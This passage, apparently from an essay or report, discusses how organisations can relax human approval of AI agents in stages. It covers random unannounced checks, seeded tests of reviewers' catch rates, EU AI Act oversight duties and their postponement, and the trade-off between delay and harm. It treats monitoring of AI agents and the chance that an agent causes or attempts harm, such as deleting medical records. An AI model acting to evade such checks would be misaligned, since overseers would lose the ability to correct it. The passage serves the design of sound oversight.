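An organisation can stop requiring approval in stages and measure the result. It could begin with one kind of action that staff can reverse, such as rescheduling appointments, and let a random tenth of those tasks run without approval. It should select whole tasks, so that errors can build up, and not tell the agent which ones it selected. Somebody who didn't approve the work then checks the outcomes of tasks with and without approval in the same way.

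If 2,000 actions a month run without approval and independent checks find no harm in three months, the rule of three puts the harm rate below one in 2,000. That is reasonable evidence for relaxing approval on similar tasks, provided mistakes don't cluster. The next step would be to remove approval from all such tasks in a few randomly chosen offices. This would show how users adapt, which they can't do when the change affects only a hidden tenth of their work. Afterwards, the organisation would keep checking a small random share of actions for as long as the agent is in use, and restore approvals after a model change until the new version has its own safety record.

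This method is unsuitable for actions whose worst result is intolerable. For example, an organisation should not let an agent run unsupervised to find out how often it deletes medical records. It can keep requiring approval for such actions, however good the agent's record is, and save reviewers' attention elsewhere.

### What European law will require

The EU's AI Act puts some of these ideas into law for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely on a system too much, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to monitor it and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Under Article 72, the system's provider must collect and analyse data on its performance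 throughout its life.

These duties address several ways review fails at scale, including when reviewers are unprepared or lack the power to refuse. But the articles set no minimum catch rate or ratio of reviewers to actions. A company could train its reviewers, give them a stop button and still not know whether they notice problems. Seeded tests and random checks would give it much better evidence that its oversight works.

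Most organisations won't have to comply with the main high-risk duties for some time. An amending regulation postponed these duties, some of them only days before they were due to apply. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration now have until 2 December 2027, and systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028. The National Law Review gives medical devices and machinery as examples of such products, and warns companies against treating the change as a general pause.

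The postponed part of the Act includes Articles 14 and 26 and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. Article 72 is in a different chapter, but it applies to high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect until the postponed rules apply. These rules would cover an agent that screens job applicants, but probably not one that issues refunds for a shop. Covered companies get an extra 16 months for stand-alone systems and 12 for systems built into products, which is long enough to run a staged pilot and fix the problems found.

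### What a better pilot costs

These measures make pilots slower and more expensive. LinkedIn's researchers pointed out that taking one feature through four stages is almost like running four experiments in a row. The plan in the table above would take at least five months even if every stage went well, and the organisation would have to pay people to check thousands of actions that turn out to be harmless.

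The larger cost may be the delayed benefits. Suppose the agent saves clerks two minutes per action, and their time costs $30 an hour. Full deployment would save $200,000 a month, so each month at a tenth of that volume loses $180,000 of those savings. Deploying at once with the weak review described at the start of this section would cause 1,620 more harms a month than deploying with the review repaired. Leaving aside the wages of extra reviewers, the delay is worthwhile if an average harm costs more than about $111 to put right. At $20 per harm, the extra harms cost about $32,000 a month, so it is cheaper to deploy now and fix the review along the way. At $1,000 per harm, they cost $1.6 million a month, and the delay is easily worthwhile.

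That calculation includes only the organisation's money. Some harms fall on customers who had no say in the decision, which is a reason to be more cautious than the calculation alone would justify. But delay can hurt people too, if the agent makes fewer mistakes than the clerks it would replace. A hospital that spent two extra years testing a tool that finds more cancers would, during that time, miss some cancers the tool would have found.

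Expensive pilots also favour large organisations. Al-Ubaydli and List warn of a similar problem in Issues in Science and Technology: Option C could steer research money towards famous professors at elite institutions. A firm with three offices can't usefully randomise staffing levels, and it may have to rely on the vendor or larger customers for evidence about how often the agent attempts harm. But it can still test its own reviewers, whose catch rate nobody else can measure for it. Reviewing 100 seeded items a month at a minute each takes less than two hours.
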